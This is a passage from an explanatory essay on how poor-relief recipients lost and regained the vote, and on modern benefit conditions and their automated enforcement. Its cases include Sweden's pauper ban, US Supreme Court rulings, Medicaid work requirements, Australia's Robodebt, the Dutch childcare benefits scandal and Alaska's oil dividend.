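*Unfortunately, You Are Not Registered to Vote* (Þorvaldsdóttir 2017) studied Reykjavik's voter rolls for 1916 and its relief records for 1910 to 1925. People often needed help because they were ill, disabled, old or widowed, or had many children. This evidence does not support the idea that people on relief had mostly themselves to blame. Relief officials wrote the relief records and had no obvious reason to make claimants look blameless.

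Sweden took longer, although the Social Democrats led almost every government from 1932. Their leader, Per Albin Hansson, had said in a 1928 speech that a good home has no favourites and no stepchildren. Socialpolitik's *Inte förrän 1945 fick fattiga rösträtt* (2018) describes it as extremely odd that lawmakers kept the ban on voting by people on poor relief in 1918, and for so long after. Most of the people still without the vote after 1921 were regular recipients of poor relief, according to Torsten Söderbergs stiftelse, a foundation that funded research on them. Others had lost the vote through bankruptcy or unpaid taxes, as Cottrell-Sundevall explains in *Money and the Vote*.

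In 1938 Nils Hellichius, a lawyer who worked for Stockholm's poor-relief board, published an article calling the voting ban a stain on public charity. He wrote that old people who lost their vote on entering a home felt it as a hard blow and a personal insult, and that the rule was increasingly difficult to apply. Sundevall credits the article with starting the work that led to repeal in 1945, at the end of the Second World War.

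Hellichius's inside knowledge of the system may have helped him more than his moral argument did. Sundevall, Berg and Sandin (2024) conclude in *An unfinished suffrage reform* that Sweden's extensions of the vote after 1921 owed more to party aims, alliances and changing circumstances than to a wish to include more voters.

After Sweden's pauper ban ended in 1945, adults could still lose the vote if a court declared them legally incompetent because of mental illness, heavy drinking or an inability to manage money. The Riksdag's *The fight for the right to vote* explains that parliament ended declarations of incompetence for adults in 1989.

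Most of these repeals came during or just after a crisis, usually alongside other measures that powerful groups wanted. None resulted from a campaign by paupers alone. Labour parties helped, but having one in government did not guarantee repeal. The Swedish ban lasted 13 years under governments that the Social Democrats mostly led, and Denmark's last rules survived several Social Democratic governments.

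### The vote in American courts

Most American pauper clauses disappeared one state at a time. New Jersey left the word "paupers" out of its 1947 constitution, and Massachusetts voters removed it from theirs in 1972. By then, a Supreme Court ruling on a poll tax had made such clauses almost impossible to enforce.

Virginia charged its residents a poll tax of $1.50 a year and let them vote in state elections only if they had paid it. The Twenty-fourth Amendment had banned such requirements in 1964, but only in federal elections. Annie Harper, a retired domestic worker, challenged the state rule. In *Harper v. Virginia State Board of Elections* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that making voters pay a fee violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that a person's wealth had nothing to do with their ability to take part in elections.

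Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought a legislature could rationally believe that a small tax encouraged civic responsibility and kept out people who did not care enough about public affairs to pay it. His dissent echoes Mill's argument that every voter should pay something. The majority answered that the vote was too important for states to restrict on such a basis.

The court soon rejected a broader version of the contribution argument. A New York law limited voting in some school district elections mainly to parents and to people who owned or rented taxable property. Morris Kramer, a stockbroker who lived with his parents, could not vote. In *Kramer v. Union Free School District* (1969), the court accepted for the sake of argument that a state might limit the vote to people with a special interest in schools, but found this law far too crude because it excluded people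 with a real interest and included others with hardly any.

After these cases, a state that took the vote from food-aid recipients would almost certainly lose in court. Some people still wanted such a law. In 1970 a man wrote to California's governor, Ronald Reagan, arguing that people on welfare had forfeited their citizenship and should lose the vote. He said such a law could be "one of the most important pieces of legislation" (Kohler-Hausmann 2015, *Guns and Butter*).

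One gap is that the Supreme Court allows unequal voting in some bodies with a narrow purpose. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), it let a Californian water district give votes only to landowners, in proportion to the value of their land. Tenants and farm workers in the district had no vote, even though a flood could destroy their homes.

Second, people with criminal convictions have much weaker protection. In 2018 Florida's voters restored the vote to most people who had completed their sentences. The legislature then decided that a sentence was not complete until the person had paid all court-ordered fines, fees and compensation. A federal appeals court upheld this rule in 2020 by six votes to four, even for people who could not afford to pay. The rule applies only after a conviction, but otherwise it works much like Denmark's old debt rule.

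### A hearing before the money stops

A secure right to vote is of limited use to people who are afraid to annoy the officials who pay their benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court gave welfare recipients some protection against such officials.

New York City could stop a family's payments after a caseworker's decision and a review on paper. The family could have a proper hearing only afterwards, and might have nothing to live on in the meantime. John Kelly and other recipients sued, with the help of lawyers who worked closely with welfare claimants.

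The court ruled by five votes to three that the city had to hold the hearing first. Recipients had to be given notice of the reasons and allowed to speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against them. They could bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to provide one. An official who had no part in the original decision had to decide the case and explain the result. The court reasoned that welfare was an entitlement, a benefit the law obliged the state to pay to everyone who qualified, so taking it away was more like taking property than ending a gift.

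A fair hearing makes it harder for an official to stop payments over a grudge, because the official has to give a reason that the rules allow. An English pauper in 1840 had no such protection, and neither did the women whose doctors threatened their benefits before *Relf v. Weinberger*.

But the ruling concerns only procedure. If the law sets a harsh condition, the hearing establishes only whether the recipient met it. Two weeks later, in *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), the court let Maryland cap payments at $250 a month regardless of how many children a family had. A legislature can also remove the basis of the right to a hearing by making a benefit discretionary. In 1996 Congress declared that the main cash programme for poor families was no longer an individual entitlement under federal law.

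The court later limited the right to a prior hearing as well. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that officials could stop disability payments before holding a hearing. It said courts should weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much another hearing would cost the government. The majority thought medical reports left less room for error, and that disabled workers were less likely than welfare recipients to be destitute. In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that George Eldridge had lost his home and furniture after his payments stopped, and that his family was sleeping in one bed.

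### The limits on buying rights

A state that may abolish a benefit would also seem free to attach conditions to it. Justice Holmes, who later wrote *Buck v. Bell*, took this view as a Massachusetts judge in 1892. When a policeman lost his job over political activity, Holmes wrote that the man might have a right to talk politics but had no right to be a policeman.

The unconstitutional conditions doctrine rejects that reasoning and holds that government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if nobody has a right to the benefit. The main worry is that a government could otherwise buy rights it has no power to take, and that the poorest people would be the easiest to persuade. Someone with savings can turn down $500 a month to keep her freedom of speech, while someone who needs the money for rent probably cannot.

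Adell Sherbert, a textile worker in South Carolina, lost her job because her religion forbade her to work on Saturdays. The state then refused her unemployment benefits because she would not accept Saturday work elsewhere. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for her, finding that the refusal forced her to choose between her faith and her benefits.

In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), the US Supreme Court struck down one-year waiting periods for welfare because they penalised people for using their right to move between states. Vivian Thompson, a pregnant 19-year-old with a small child, had moved from Massachusetts to Connecticut to be near her mother. Connecticut refused her welfare because she had lived there for less than a year. The ruling removed one of the last remnants of the old settlement laws.

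The doctrine is much less reliable than these cases suggest, because the court distinguishes between punishing people for using a right and declining to pay for it. In *Harris v. McRae* (1980), it held that Congress could refuse to fund most abortions for women on Medicaid, although the constitution then protected the right to an abortion. In *Lyng v. UAW* (1988), it let Congress deny extra food stamps to households that became poorer because a member was on strike.

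Whether a scheme looks like a fine or a bonus can depend on how lawmakers describe the same payments. One state might pay everyone $500 a month and deduct $100 from people who join a protest. Another might pay everyone $400 and add $100 for people who stay at home. In both states, protesters end up with $400 and everyone else with $500. To tell a fine from a bonus, a court has to decide what people would normally have received, and it has no entirely neutral way of doing this.

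Courts also sometimes deny that the claimant gave up any right. Barbara James, a mother in the Bronx, lost her benefits after she refused to let a caseworker into her home. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the visit was not a search in the constitutional sense, and that it would have been reasonable even if it were. Homeowners who claimed a tax deduction for mortgage interest did not have to accept such visits.

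Voting has stronger protection than privacy in the home. A law that paid people to stay away from the polls would be open to challenge under both this doctrine and *Harper*, and federal law makes it a crime to pay someone to vote or not to vote in a federal election. But the constitutional rules mostly bind governments, so a private company or charity can usually attach such conditions to its own money unless a statute forbids it.

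### Article 25

The United Nations adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1966. It is the most widely accepted treaty on political rights, has been in force since 1976 and binds more than 170 states. Article 25 gives every citizen the right to vote in genuine elections by universal and equal suffrage and secret ballot, "without unreasonable restrictions". States may not discriminate on grounds that include property, social origin and "other status".

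The article does not mention public benefits. In 1996 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, advised that property requirements for voting are unreasonable. Barring relief recipients from voting would be very hard to distinguish from a property requirement, since people qualify for relief by having too little.

The article leaves more room for other exclusions. It covers only citizens, and the committee accepted in 1996 that proven mental incapacity could be a reason to deny the vote. Countries could therefore still exclude some people under guardianship, as Sweden did until 1989. The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), ruling that Hungary could not automatically take away a man's vote because he was under partial guardianship for a psychiatric condition.

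Enforcement is the treaty's main weakness. Individuals can complain to the committee only if their state has accepted a separate protocol, and the committee cannot force a government to follow its findings. The United States has not accepted the protocol, and when it ratified the covenant in 1992, it declared that the main articles would not by themselves be enforceable in American courts. States may also suspend article 25, but not the ban on torture, during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, as long as they go no further than the situation strictly requires.

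Still, the covenant adds a protection that national law lacks, because a parliament that can repeal its own statutes cannot change an international obligation by itself. The covenant also has no clause that allows states to withdraw.

### What had made the old rules possible

Four arrangements did much to create or preserve the old penalties. Reformers eventually changed each one, though rarely all at once.

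| Arrangement | What it made possible | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Local discretion | Officials decided who was deserving and what counted as relief | Fixed rules, such as Denmark's 1933 default that help costs no rights |
| Taxpayer control of relief boards | People who paid for relief could set terms that kept claimants away | Equal votes for English guardians from 1894; nationally funded pensions from 1908 |
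| Relief treated as debt | A person could lose rights for years after the help had ended | Pensions and insurance that nobody had to repay; easier repayment rules in Sweden from 1939 |
| No right of appeal | A board's mistake or prejudice was usually final | Appeals in Sweden from 1919; hearings before payments stop in the United States from 1970 |

No single arrangement was essential to the harm. England took the vote from paupers without treating relief as a debt, and Finland let people appeal but still wrongly removed many from the register. Local discretion combined with taxpayer control probably did the most harm, because the people who judged claimants saved money by rejecting them.

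Sweden had an extreme version of this combination. Under the ordinance of 1871, a poor-relief board could have a recipient beaten for laziness, drinking or carelessness, and the recipient could not complain to any higher authority. Sweden had about 2,500 municipalities, most of them small and rural. As young people moved to the towns, many of these municipalities had more old people to support and fewer taxpayers. Socialpolitik cites this strain on local budgets as one reason municipalities resisted reform.

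Moving decisions to a higher level of government helps only if that level has different interests and stricter rules. North Carolina's Eugenics Board, a state body, held hearings and allowed appeals but still approved nearly every petition in its early years. People also need a clear rule on which to base an appeal. Sweden's Social Services Act of 1982 promised a reasonable standard of living but set no penalty for municipalities that failed to provide it. In 1998 parliament added a national minimum for social assistance, and almost every municipality soon paid exactly that amount.

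## Benefit conditions today and their automated enforcement

Americans who receive food aid or public health insurance in 2026 keep the right to vote and can appeal if their benefits stop. They can still lose those benefits for working too few hours, or for failing to prove that they worked enough. These conditions do not restrict political rights, but much of their effect depends on how officials check compliance. Officials increasingly use computers for this, and governments in Australia and the Netherlands demanded money from very large numbers of people who did not owe it.

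### The Medicaid work requirement

A tax and spending law that Congress passed in 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer to keep their health insurance. The requirement applies mainly to people who joined through the optional expansions that most states adopted, largely low-income adults without children at home. According to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), nearly 20 million people, or one American in 17, were insured through these expansions in 2025.

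In June 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, issued its detailed *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule*, which covers adults aged 19 to 64 who are not pregnant or on Medicare. Each month they must do 80 hours of work, community service or a work programme, be in education at least half-time, or combine these activities to reach 80 hours. Earning $580 a month also counts, because that is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A cook paid $20 an hour therefore qualifies after 29 hours, while a volunteer has to do all 80.

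The rule exempts several groups, including parents and carers of disabled people or children under 14, people who are disabled or "medically frail", Native Americans and people in addiction treatment. States must check people when they apply and at each renewal, which will now come twice a year instead of once. If a state cannot confirm that someone complies or is exempt, it sends a notice, and the person has 30 days to prove it.

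Applicants must have met the requirement for at least one month before the month in which they apply. Suppose a warehouse worker loses his job in March, spends April looking for another and applies for Medicaid in May. His state would look at April, when he earned nothing, and could turn him down unless he was exempt or had spent the month volunteering, training or studying. States can choose to excuse people in counties where unemployment is at least 8 percent or one and a half times the national rate.

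Supporters argue that the requirement will help people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, as WNYC's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules* reports. These aims don't fit together very well, because someone who takes a job at $900 a month to meet the requirement stays insured at public expense. Most of the saving therefore has to come from people who leave Medicaid or never get on it, much as the workhouse saved money by keeping people off relief.

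Estimates of how many people will lose Medicaid differ widely. CMS expects 2.3 million people to lose it in 2027 and 3.1 to 3.3 million a year after that, while the Urban Institute, a research organisation, projects between 4.9 and 10.1 million in 2028, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Congressional Budget Office projects 5.3 million more uninsured people by 2034, a narrower measure because it excludes people who lose Medicaid but find other insurance.

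### The Arkansas experience

Arkansas was the first state to try a Medicaid work requirement, in June 2018. People aged 30 to 49 had to work or do something equivalent for 80 hours a month and report it online every month. The state removed anyone who missed three months in a year. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by spring 2019, when a federal judge stopped the work requirement.

Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed nearly 6,000 low-income adults by telephone, about half before the policy and half while it was in force. They compared the targeted age group with other Arkansans and with people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. Because Arkansas used Medicaid money to buy private "marketplace" plans for many people, they counted Medicaid and marketplace coverage together.

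| Group | Covered in 2016 | Covered in 2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 | 70.5% | 63.7% | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8% | 55.7% | +3.9 |
| Other states, aged 30–49 | 59.0% | 60.4% | +1.4 |
| Other states, other ages | 46.2% | 44.9% | −1.3 |

In Arkansas, the targeted group, people aged 30 to 49, did 10.7 points worse than other ages, while in the other states that age group did 2.7 points better. The difference is 13.4 points, or 13.2 after adjusting for factors such as education and sex. This comparison accounts for anything that affected all Arkansans or everyone aged 30 to 49, but not for anything that affected only Arkansans of that age. The margin of error is also wide, from about 3 to 23 points. By the same comparison, the share with no insurance at all rose by 7.1 points.

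Employment did not change significantly, but the requirement probably could have moved few people into work, because nearly 97 percent of the targeted group already met it or should have been exempt before it began. Even if everyone else had found a job, compliance could have risen by only three or four points, which a survey of this size might easily miss. The result therefore does not prove that work requirements never get anyone into work.

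Many people lost insurance because they did not know about the rule or could not deal with it. A third of insured people in the targeted group had heard nothing about it. Only about half of those the state had told to report did so regularly. The most common reason people gave for not reporting was that they thought they did not meet the requirements, but all 22 who gave that reason did qualify, judging by their other answers. A third of the people who did not report had no internet access.

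Officials replied that the policy needed more time to affect employment. Sommers, Chen and colleagues, in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, followed up in late 2019 and still found no increase in employment after 18 months, though the requirement was not in force for the second half of that period. Most of the lost coverage had returned after the court order. Among people in the targeted age group who had lost coverage during the previous year, 64 percent said they had put off taking medicines because of the cost. Some of them would have lost coverage without the requirement, since people move on and off Medicaid in every state.

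### Nebraska and the national delay

Nebraska started the new national Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026 for applicants and in July for people already enrolled. Its Medicaid director said in an interview, cited in Becker's *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*, that the state can use income and health records to check about 74 percent of people with no extra paperwork. Arkansas, by contrast, had relied heavily on people's own monthly reports.

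More than nine in ten of the Nebraskans due for renewal in July and August kept their Medicaid coverage. The state refused 533, and ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026) notes that only 43 of them had failed to meet the work requirement itself. Nearly all the others had not sent in the information the state asked for. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) attributes these losses to red tape. The centre's director is a critic of the policy, and some of the people who did not reply may have been out of work. But if Nebraskans resemble the people surveyed in Arkansas, most of those who did not reply would have qualified. The centre also points to 4,434 applicants whom the state did not enrol for "any other reason", a category nobody has yet explained.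 Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes a cancer patient who was told that he had lost his coverage.

An invented example shows why good records matter. Suppose 100,000 people are due for renewal, and 97,000 of them comply or are exempt. The state's computers confirm that 74,000 qualify, so the state asks the other 26,000 for documents. Of those, 23,000 are entitled to stay insured. If three in ten of them fail to send the right documents in time, 6,900 people wrongly lose their insurance, more than twice the 3,000 who were not complying. If the computers could confirm 90,000, the number wrongly removed would fall to 2,100.

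CMS seems to accept this reasoning. On 13 November 2026 it let states delay all removals and refusals under the requirement until July 2027, and urged them to use data they already hold before asking people for documents. Some states still run Medicaid on decades-old computer systems. The federal government is providing $200 million in grants for new systems, and technology companies have pledged another $600 million in free and discounted services.

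States have until 11 December to say whether they will use the delay. About a dozen have said they will, while Iowa, which starts on 1 December, declined. A federal court in Boston has ruled that the requirement's rules should not apply to medically frail people, which leaves states unsure how to treat them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and want to reverse the requirement, though President Trump could veto a repeal.

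The same 2025 law extended work rules for food aid to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. The number of people on food aid fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, and state officials blamed their own difficulties in carrying out the new rules, ABC News reports.

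### Robodebt

In Nebraska, a person doesn't have to prove anything if the records show a match. Australia used the same kind of matching to accuse people of owing money. Its welfare department began the scheme that became known as Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11.

Australians on unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the department reduced that fortnight's payment if they had earned too much. The tax office had only annual earnings figures. Robodebt divided each person's annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the system calculated an overpayment.

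For example, a student who works full-time for half the year at A$1,500 a fortnight earns A$19,500. For the other 13 fortnights she studies, earns nothing, reports no income and receives full benefit. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, so she appears to have earned A$750 in every fortnight, including the ones she spent studying. Under a simplified rule that takes away 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefit. That makes a debt of A$3,900, although she reported her income correctly and received what the law allowed.

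The method works only for someone who earns the same amount all year, and few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that students fare especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Since the 1980s, governments had designed benefits so that people could take irregular work without losing out, and averaging retroactively undid this.

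The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Officials who found a mismatch used to investigate it themselves, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the recipient, who had to explain the difference, often with payslips from several years earlier. If the recipient did not answer or could not find the payslips, the department used the averaged figure and started collecting the debt. Each case took almost no human work, so the department could send about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases it had previously handled in a year.

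Over four and a half years the department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26, which did not require artificial intelligence.

People noticed the problem quickly. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, as he recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Recipients compared their letters online, and many appealed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept the loss and keep averaging for everyone else, including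 people who did not know they could appeal. The right to a hearing, which had taken claimants so long to win, therefore did little to correct a mistake built into the system.

A test case that Deanna Amato brought in the Federal Court stopped the scheme. In November 2019, the government conceded in that case that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It then cancelled or repaid the debts and settled a class action. A royal commission sat from 2022 and heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when he published the report. SBS reported that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought a compensation scheme would be too complicated and preferred to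 raise benefits for everyone.

In June 2026 a court nonetheless approved a second settlement for victims, worth A$475 million and the largest in an Australian class action. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is well above the sum of all the unlawful debts. In September parliament passed a law so that about 125,000 people could receive this compensation without paying tax on it or losing benefits, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* explains.

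### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved a real learning algorithm, but a harsh repayment rule caused most of the harm. Since 2005 the Dutch tax authority had paid working parents a large part of their childcare costs in advance, and parents had to pay the rest. After a fraud by a Bulgarian gang came to light in 2013, politicians demanded tougher checks.

From that year the authority used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score. Amnesty International, which examined the model in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reports that one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official checked the applications with the highest scores. The official could see that a score was high but not why, and parents could not find out either, so it was hard for anyone to notice that a parent was under suspicion partly for being foreign.

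A check could ruin a parent financially because the authority could reclaim the entire benefit over a small mistake. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 in a year, of which the state paid €10,000 and she was supposed to pay €2,000. If she had receipts for only €1,800 of her share, the authority decided she had not been entitled to any of the benefit and demanded the whole €10,000, rather than the missing €200 or a proportion of the benefit. It could do the same over a missing signature. When it classed a parent as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, it also refused her a normal repayment plan, so it could take the money out of her wages and other benefits. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

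These parents kept the vote, unlike Danes who once owed money for poor relief, but some lost their homes or jobs, and many were in debt for years. Authorities placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care. It is uncertain how many of those placements the debts caused, because families in money trouble are more likely to come to the attention of child protection anyway.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez began to see a pattern among clients who used the same childminding agency. The authority had stopped benefits for many of the agency's parents at once. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families in 2017. The members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained documents the authority had not wanted to release. In December 2020 a parliamentary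 committee called the result an unprecedented injustice, and blamed the ministers, the parliament that had written the law and the judges who had upheld it.

The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. The state cancelled victims' debts and offered each recognised parent at least €30,000. It first expected around 26,000 victims, but nearly 70,000 parents applied and it recognised roughly 40,000. Working out each family's full losses has taken years. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

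A fairer risk score would have changed which parents the authority checked, but some who had lost a receipt would still have been ruined. Proportional repayment would have protected nearly all of them, regardless of whom the algorithm flagged.

### Two later cases

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer scoring system, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the system. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. Developers adjusted the training data until this bias had largely gone. The city abandoned the system after a 2023 trial on real applications, in which it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead and did no better than caseworkers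 at finding applications with real problems.

The test did much less damage than Robodebt because the city ran it before relying on the system and was willing to stop. The result also suggests that a system trained on fair data can still be unfair in use.

Britain's tax authority was less careful in 2025, when it stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because border records suggested they had left the country and not come back. Many had only been on holiday. The records often missed return journeys, for example when a family from Northern Ireland flew home through Dublin. English overseers in 1875 had let some disqualified men vote because their lists had gaps, but with automatic matching, gaps in the records cost people money they were entitled to. The authority apologised and promised to check employment records before suspending anyone else's payments.

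### Whether conditions affect voting

Nearly everyone in these cases could vote, or at least had not lost the vote because of a benefit. But people who have learned that officials do not listen to them may conclude that voting will not get them heard either. If so, a strict programme could stop recipients from voting even though no law bars them.

The political scientist Joe Soss (1999) put forward this idea in *Lessons of Welfare*. He interviewed people in two American programmes. In the main cash welfare programme for poor families, caseworkers had broad power over clients and called them in repeatedly. Disability insurance had clearer rules and mostly left people alone. Welfare clients tended to think that speaking up was pointless or even risky, and that government in general worked the way the welfare office did. Disability clients were more likely to think that officials would respond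 to them. In national survey data, people on cash welfare voted less than otherwise similar people, but people on disability insurance did not.

These are correlations. People qualify for disability insurance by having worked long enough, and they may have been readier to vote to begin with. *From Policy to Polity* (Bruch, Ferree and Soss 2010) dealt with part of this problem by following poor parents in 20 American cities over several years and accounting for earlier differences between them. Cash welfare, the most controlling of the programmes studied, was still associated with less participation. Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents a part in running its centres, was associated with more. Even so, an event such as a divorce could have both put a family on welfare and left it less time for politics.

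Losing a benefit may also affect voter turnout. Tennessee removed about 170,000 adults from Medicaid in 2005 to save money. Haselswerdt and Michener (2019), in *Disenrolled*, found that turnout then fell more in counties where more people had lost coverage. The Tennessee cut is the closest available parallel to the current work requirement, but the study compares counties and cannot show which residents did not vote.

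Experiments provide firmer evidence, though on narrower questions. In 2008 Oregon had too little money to cover everyone who wanted Medicaid, so it held a lottery for the chance to apply. *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation* (Baicker and Finkelstein 2019) matched the people on the lottery list to voting records. Medicaid raised turnout in that November's presidential election by about 7 percent, or two or three extra voters for every hundred people who gained coverage. By the 2010 elections the effect had disappeared. One possible explanation for the increase is that federal law requires American benefit offices to offer applicants voter registration, so some of the new voters may have filled in a form they would not otherwise have seen.

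Finland's basic income experiment comes closer to testing conditions themselves. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, who could not opt out. The amount was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit after tax, but recipients no longer had to look for work or report to officials to get it, and they kept it if they found a job. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, in *Policy Feedback and Voter Turnout*, compared the recipients' voting records with those of unemployed people who had stayed on the ordinary benefit. The basic income raised turnout in municipal elections by about 3 percentage points, and by 6 to 8 points among people who were otherwise unlikely to vote. They found no clear effect in national elections. Surveys suggested that recipients also came to trust politicians and officials somewhat more.

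From late 2020, the non-profit OpenResearch tested cash payments without changing anyone's benefit rules. It gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman et al., 2024) found that the larger payments had little or no effect on whether people voted or on their political views.

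The two trials are a bit too small to show that removing conditions raises turnout while money alone does not. If about half of each group votes, the American comparison has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, before any adjustment for how often people had voted in the past, so an effect as large as Finland's could go undetected. The Finnish trial also changed more than the conditions, since people who found work ended up with more money than they would have had on the ordinary benefit, and all 2,000 participants knew they were part of a famous experiment.

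Still, the 3-point gain from dropping the paperwork is worth taking seriously, because it came from random assignment and was largest among the people least likely to vote. Neither trial tested harsher conditions or false debt notices, so we have only weaker evidence, such as the Tennessee study, on how those experiences affect voting.

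## Payments funded by resource wealth

Taxes on people's property, work and spending paid for nearly all the benefits described so far, and many taxpayers wanted to support fewer claimants or spend less on each. A government with enough oil can pay people without taxing their work, which removes one motive for attaching harsh conditions to benefits. It may also remove one source of people's power over the government. Alaska, Kuwait and Norway have all shared out oil money for decades, with very different results for political rights.

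### Alaska's yearly dividend

In 1976, with oil about to flow from the state's north coast, Alaskan voters amended their constitution to create the Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals goes into it. The aims were to save for the future and to stop the state from wasting a windfall, as the Alaska Supreme Court explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state can spend what the fund's investments earn but cannot spend the principal without another constitutional amendment.

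Alaska's Permanent Fund has grown to $91.9 billion. It recently sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Most of this money pays for schools, health care and other public services in a state with no income tax, and part of it goes to residents as a yearly dividend.

The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, so a long-standing resident could receive $1,050 and a newcomer $50. Two recent arrivals, Ronald and Patricia Zobel, sued, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that the plan violated equal protection. Each year since then, Alaska has paid all recipients the same amount, starting with $1,000 in 1982.

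To qualify for Alaska's payment, a person must apply, have lived in the state for all of the previous calendar year, and be a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or person granted asylum. The eligibility section of the Alaska Statutes (2024) includes children, whose parents apply for them. It sets no means test or work requirement, but a man who refuses to register for possible military conscription is ineligible.

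The Alaska Division of Elections' *Voter Information* explains that applying for the dividend also registers eligible people to vote unless they opt out, under a measure Alaskans approved in 2016. The old pauper bans, by contrast, took the vote away from people who received poor relief.

### Who decides the amount

A statute sets the formula for the dividend. The fund's managers add up its net income over five years and take 21 percent. The state divides half of that equally among the people who qualify. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion, and 21 percent of it would be $4.2 billion. Half of that, shared among 600,000 people, would be $3,500 each.

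In 2016, after oil prices had fallen sharply, the legislature voted about $1.36 billion for dividends under this formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it, and each recipient got $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed dividends to be paid automatically under the formula, without a yearly vote that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that money can leave the fund only through the ordinary budget. The legislature can therefore vote for less than the formula amount, and the governor can cut it further.

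The dividend is therefore only partly an entitlement. An applicant can appeal if officials wrongly find her ineligible, but she cannot sue for the amount in the formula.

The legislature has not followed the formula since. For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for $2.37 billion, enough to pay about $3,650 each. The House voted for $992 million, or $1,500 each, and the Senate cut this to $674 million, or $1,000 each, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). The final budget added a $200 energy payment, which high oil prices made affordable. The 2025 dividend was also $1,000, the lowest ever after inflation, as Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. The House passed the 2026 budget by 21 votes to 19, and the Miami Herald reports that the Republican minority wanted larger payments.

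Cutting the dividend works much like a tax of the same amount on every resident. Paying $1,000 instead of $3,650 costs a family of three $7,950, which is a fifth of a $40,000 annual income but only 2 percent of a $400,000 one. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the full dividend, makes a similar argument. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026), he estimates that the formula would have paid $2,910 in 2019, when the state paid $1,606.

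Nearly every adult recipient can vote, yet this has not kept the payment at the level set by statute. Voters seem to have some influence. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). But many of the same voters also want good schools and no income tax, and for most of them the dividend is a useful extra. People who had to live on such a payment would presumably fight harder for it, and would suffer far more if they lost.

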